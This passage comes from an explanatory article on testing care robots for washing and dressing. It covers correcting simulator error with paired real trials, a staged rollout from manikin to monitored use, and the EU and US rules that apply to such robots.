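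| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same general-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, simulating 700 extra objects narrowed the 90% range modestly, from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. For the general-purpose policy, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations, because by then nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

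The team also found ways to make paired real and simulated trials agree better. A policy with some randomness in its movements may succeed once and fail the next time from the same position, so they compared each real trial with the average of 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions. They also used the same random seed in both settings. A care team could similarly average simulated trials with small changes in the position of the patient's arm.

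Results from two versions of the simulator that differed in lighting correlated at about 0.97. This is another reason not to rely on agreement between simulators, though two separate physics engines would probably agree less closely.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator for fine manipulation tasks. It calculates one range for the simulator's error and another for the simulated average, then adds them together. It assigns about nine tenths of the permitted chance of error to the first range, which makes sense because that range is based on far fewer trials.

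For a care robot, the paired real and simulated trials must be a random sample of the situations the estimate is meant to cover. If Peng's team had paired trials only in the familiar tableware scene, the correction would have been 4 points, but the real violation rate in the changed scenes was 59%. Similarly, a team that pairs only healthy volunteers with simulated healthy bodies learns nothing about the simulator's error for patients with contractures.

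The other condition concerns rare harm, since the method suits common outcomes, such as missed skin or average force, much better than rare injuries. Suppose the simulated clamping rate is 0.1%, and 30 pairs of simulated and real trials contain no clamp. The correction is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.1%. But 30 real trials without a clamp can't rule out a real rate of nearly 10%, and running more simulations won't lower that bound.

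### From a manikin to monitored use

Because some injuries are rare, a robot should be introduced in stages. Each stage adds something the previous one lacked, while limiting the harm an undiscovered failure can do. The criteria below are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Stage | What it newly reveals | Evidence for moving on | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikin | Errors in real sensors, motors, cloth and friction | Forces stay within limits and roughly match simulation | Excess force, or a failure that simulation never showed |
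| Physical twin | How the robot reacts to a stiff joint | It stops or changes course near every programmed limit | It keeps pushing beyond a limit |
| Healthy volunteers | Flinching, discomfort and real soft tissue | No unexpected pain, and every request to stop works | Pain, or a movement that causes a spike in force |
| Supervised trials with intended users | Spasms, fatigue, fragile skin and trouble communicating | Clinicians find no harm during the trial or at follow-up | Any injury or missed request to stop |
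| Monitored use | Rare failures and slow effects | Continued use depends on regular review | A serious incident, or a rising failure rate |

Testers should set the number of trials and the limits before each stage. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop after a good run or excuse a bad one.

#### Manikin

Testing on a manikin uses the real robot without putting a person at risk. Miller's team had to address several differences between the simulated and physical robots before their bed-to-wheelchair transfer worked. The real robot's arms yielded to contact in a way the simulation hadn't modelled, and a built-in monitor stopped the robot whenever it came too close to losing its balance. The team also had to match the simulated manikin's shape to the real one.

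The successful transfer is limited evidence about the policy. The robot replayed a recorded movement and didn't adjust to what was happening, so the trial couldn't show what the policy would do if a patient began to slip. The manikin was also 155 cm tall and far lighter than an adult of that height.

Ban and colleagues had to retrain their robot after testing it with a manikin. Its policy for helping a seated person stand up had worked in simulation, but with the manikin its arms didn't reliably rise high enough to give support. The team retrained the policy on five real demonstrations, totaling less than six and a half minutes, and the robot then helped a person to stand. One person is too few to tell how well the retrained policy works for others. After any such retraining, the robot should pass the manikin test again before it touches anyone.

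#### Physical twin

An ordinary manikin can't reproduce the range of joint limits found in patients. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) used a humanoid robot as the person instead. A second robot, trained in simulation, pulled a hospital gown sleeve onto the humanoid's arm. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with a straight arm and in all 20 with a bent elbow, where the force never exceeded 3.33 newtons. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 14%.

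Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, take this further with a motorised shoulder whose joint limits researchers can change in software. It has a ball-and-socket joint and also reproduces the movement of the shoulder blade. The arm moves freely within a programmed cone. Outside the cone, the motors push back like a spring:

resisting torque = k × angle beyond the limit

The constant k sets the stiffness. With k at 1 newton-metre per radian, an arm 10 degrees past its limit meets a torque of about 0.17 newton-metres. A narrower cone imitates a stiffer shoulder, so one device can represent many patients. The device also measures its own joint angles directly, which is difficult in a person because the shoulder blade moves under the skin.

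The team tested cones of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, each at three stiffnesses. The typical torque error was between 0.019 and 0.086 newton-metres. An error of 0.086 would be about half of the 0.17 newton-metres in the example, so the device is less accurate close to a soft limit. In other tests, a robot arm lifted the device by its upper arm and from under the armpit, as a carer might during a transfer.

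The twin's forces are deliberately small. The motors in its ball-and-socket joint can supply only 8 newton-metres, and holding up the arm takes between 2.2 and 6.6 of that. The remainder can be too little to resist even a light push on the wrist. The twin is therefore better for testing whether a robot detects resistance and changes course than for testing whether it would injure someone.

All the cones in these accuracy tests were preset. The next step is to have clinicians measure real patients' ranges of motion, program them into the device, and run the dressing or washing policy without giving it the limits. Some patients' ranges should stay unused until the final test. The device has no skin and doesn't simulate reactions to pain, so it complements the soft manikin rather than replacing it.

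#### Healthy volunteers

Volunteers have real skin and muscle, react to the robot, and can say that something hurts before it causes an injury. But they also help the robot without meaning to, which is the main risk in interpreting these trials. Someone who lifts an elbow to let the sleeve past may turn a failure into a success, so testers should record the person's movements and ask some volunteers to stay limp.

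A clear definition of success makes results easier to compare. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), which moved from simulation to a manikin and then to people, counted a trial as a success only if the garment covered a marker placed 80% of the way up the upper arm. A care team would need a similar fixed rule for contact, such as a limit on peak force for each part of the body.

Starting slowly makes sense. The 2019 dressing study, for example, reduced the robot's movements to 40% of their trained size on real hardware. Because a slow robot gives people more time to react and carries less energy into a collision, a team has to repeat the tests at any higher speed it plans to use with patients.

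The number of people matters as well as the number of trials. If 12 volunteers each complete 50 washes without pain, those 600 washes don't show that fewer than 1 in 200 people would feel pain, because someone with a sensitive shoulder might feel it every time. Testing 12 people can only rule out pain in more than about 22% of people.

#### Supervised trials with intended users

Feeding robots have gone further than washing robots at this stage. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes earlier trials in homes, offices and cafeterias. One team first studied the needs of 21 people with disabilities, then tested its robot at home for five days with two users. In another trial, 11 older adults controlled a feeding arm by voice. The robot sometimes responded late, and ambiguous commands led to movements the user hadn't intended.

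During washing, "a bit higher" could mean further up the arm or further from the skin. A contact simulation would miss a robot's misunderstanding of that instruction, because the problem starts before the robot touches anyone.

The first participants should be people who can feel the contact and stop the robot themselves, even if others need the robot more. People with nerve damage or dementia lack some of these protections, so they need a separate trial with lower force limits and closer supervision. A successful trial with stroke patients is only weak evidence that the robot is safe for people with brittle bones.

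A carer should be able to stop the robot and free the person at any moment. Clinicians should check the skin and joints again over the following days, because some pressure damage isn't visible straight away. The team should pause the trial after any injury until it has found the cause, even if the injury rate is within the limit it set.

#### Monitored use

Daily use finally produces enough washes to measure rare failures. A robot that washes 20 residents twice a day does 14,600 washes in a year. A year without a clamped arm would suggest a rate below about 1 in 4,900 washes for those residents. But with only 20 people in the sample, up to about 14% of other residents might have a condition that makes the robot fail.

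The robot should log contact forces, stops and unfinished washes, and staff should report skin marks and refusals. A resident who goes back to being washed by hand without complaining may have had a problem that no sensor recorded.

Each failure the simulator missed can also help improve it. The team should try to reproduce the failure in simulation. If they can't, the model lacks something, such as wet cloth or a particular spasm, and they can add it and rerun the old tests. After any change to the policy, the robot must at least repeat the simulation and manikin tests. If the change affects how the robot touches people, it also needs new volunteer trials.

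### Which rules apply

The rules depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for a disability. A robot sold to wash people with paralysis could therefore be a medical device, while the same robot sold as a household convenience might not be.

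ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for personal care robots that aren't medical devices. It covers robots that physically assist people. ISO's draft revision broadens the scope to service robots in general, so a manufacturer needs to check which edition is in force. Following the standard is usually voluntary, but doing so can help a manufacturer show that it has met legal requirements.

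The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, is due to apply from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those that arise when it shares a space with people. The technical file can include calculations and test results, so a simulation can support the risk assessment, but a high success rate in simulation does not replace showing that the physical machine is safe.

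The medical-device rules more explicitly mention modelling research as design evidence, provided someone has already shown that it is valid. The manufacturer also needs a clinical evaluation, so simulated patients alone would not be enough for a new kind of washing robot.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on the credibility of computer models in medical-device submissions in November 2023. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA expects a manufacturer to state the question that the model should help answer, how it will use the model, and how much the decision depends on the model. The more serious the consequences of a wrong answer, the stronger the FDA expects the evidence for the model to be.

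For a washing robot, the question might be whether the peak force on an arm with a contracture stays below 35 newtons. An error may do little harm if the simulation only helps to choose which poses to test on a physical twin. If the simulation replaces those tests, an error could break someone's arm, so the manufacturer would need close agreement with forces measured in comparable cases. The guidance covers physics-based models, not stand-alone machine-learning models, so it applies much better to a simulated body than to a video model that predicts what a robot will do.

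Research on care robots pays limited attention to such rules. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards. A team that reads the rules only after its volunteer trials may find that it didn't record the forces, failures or software versions that an application for approval needs.
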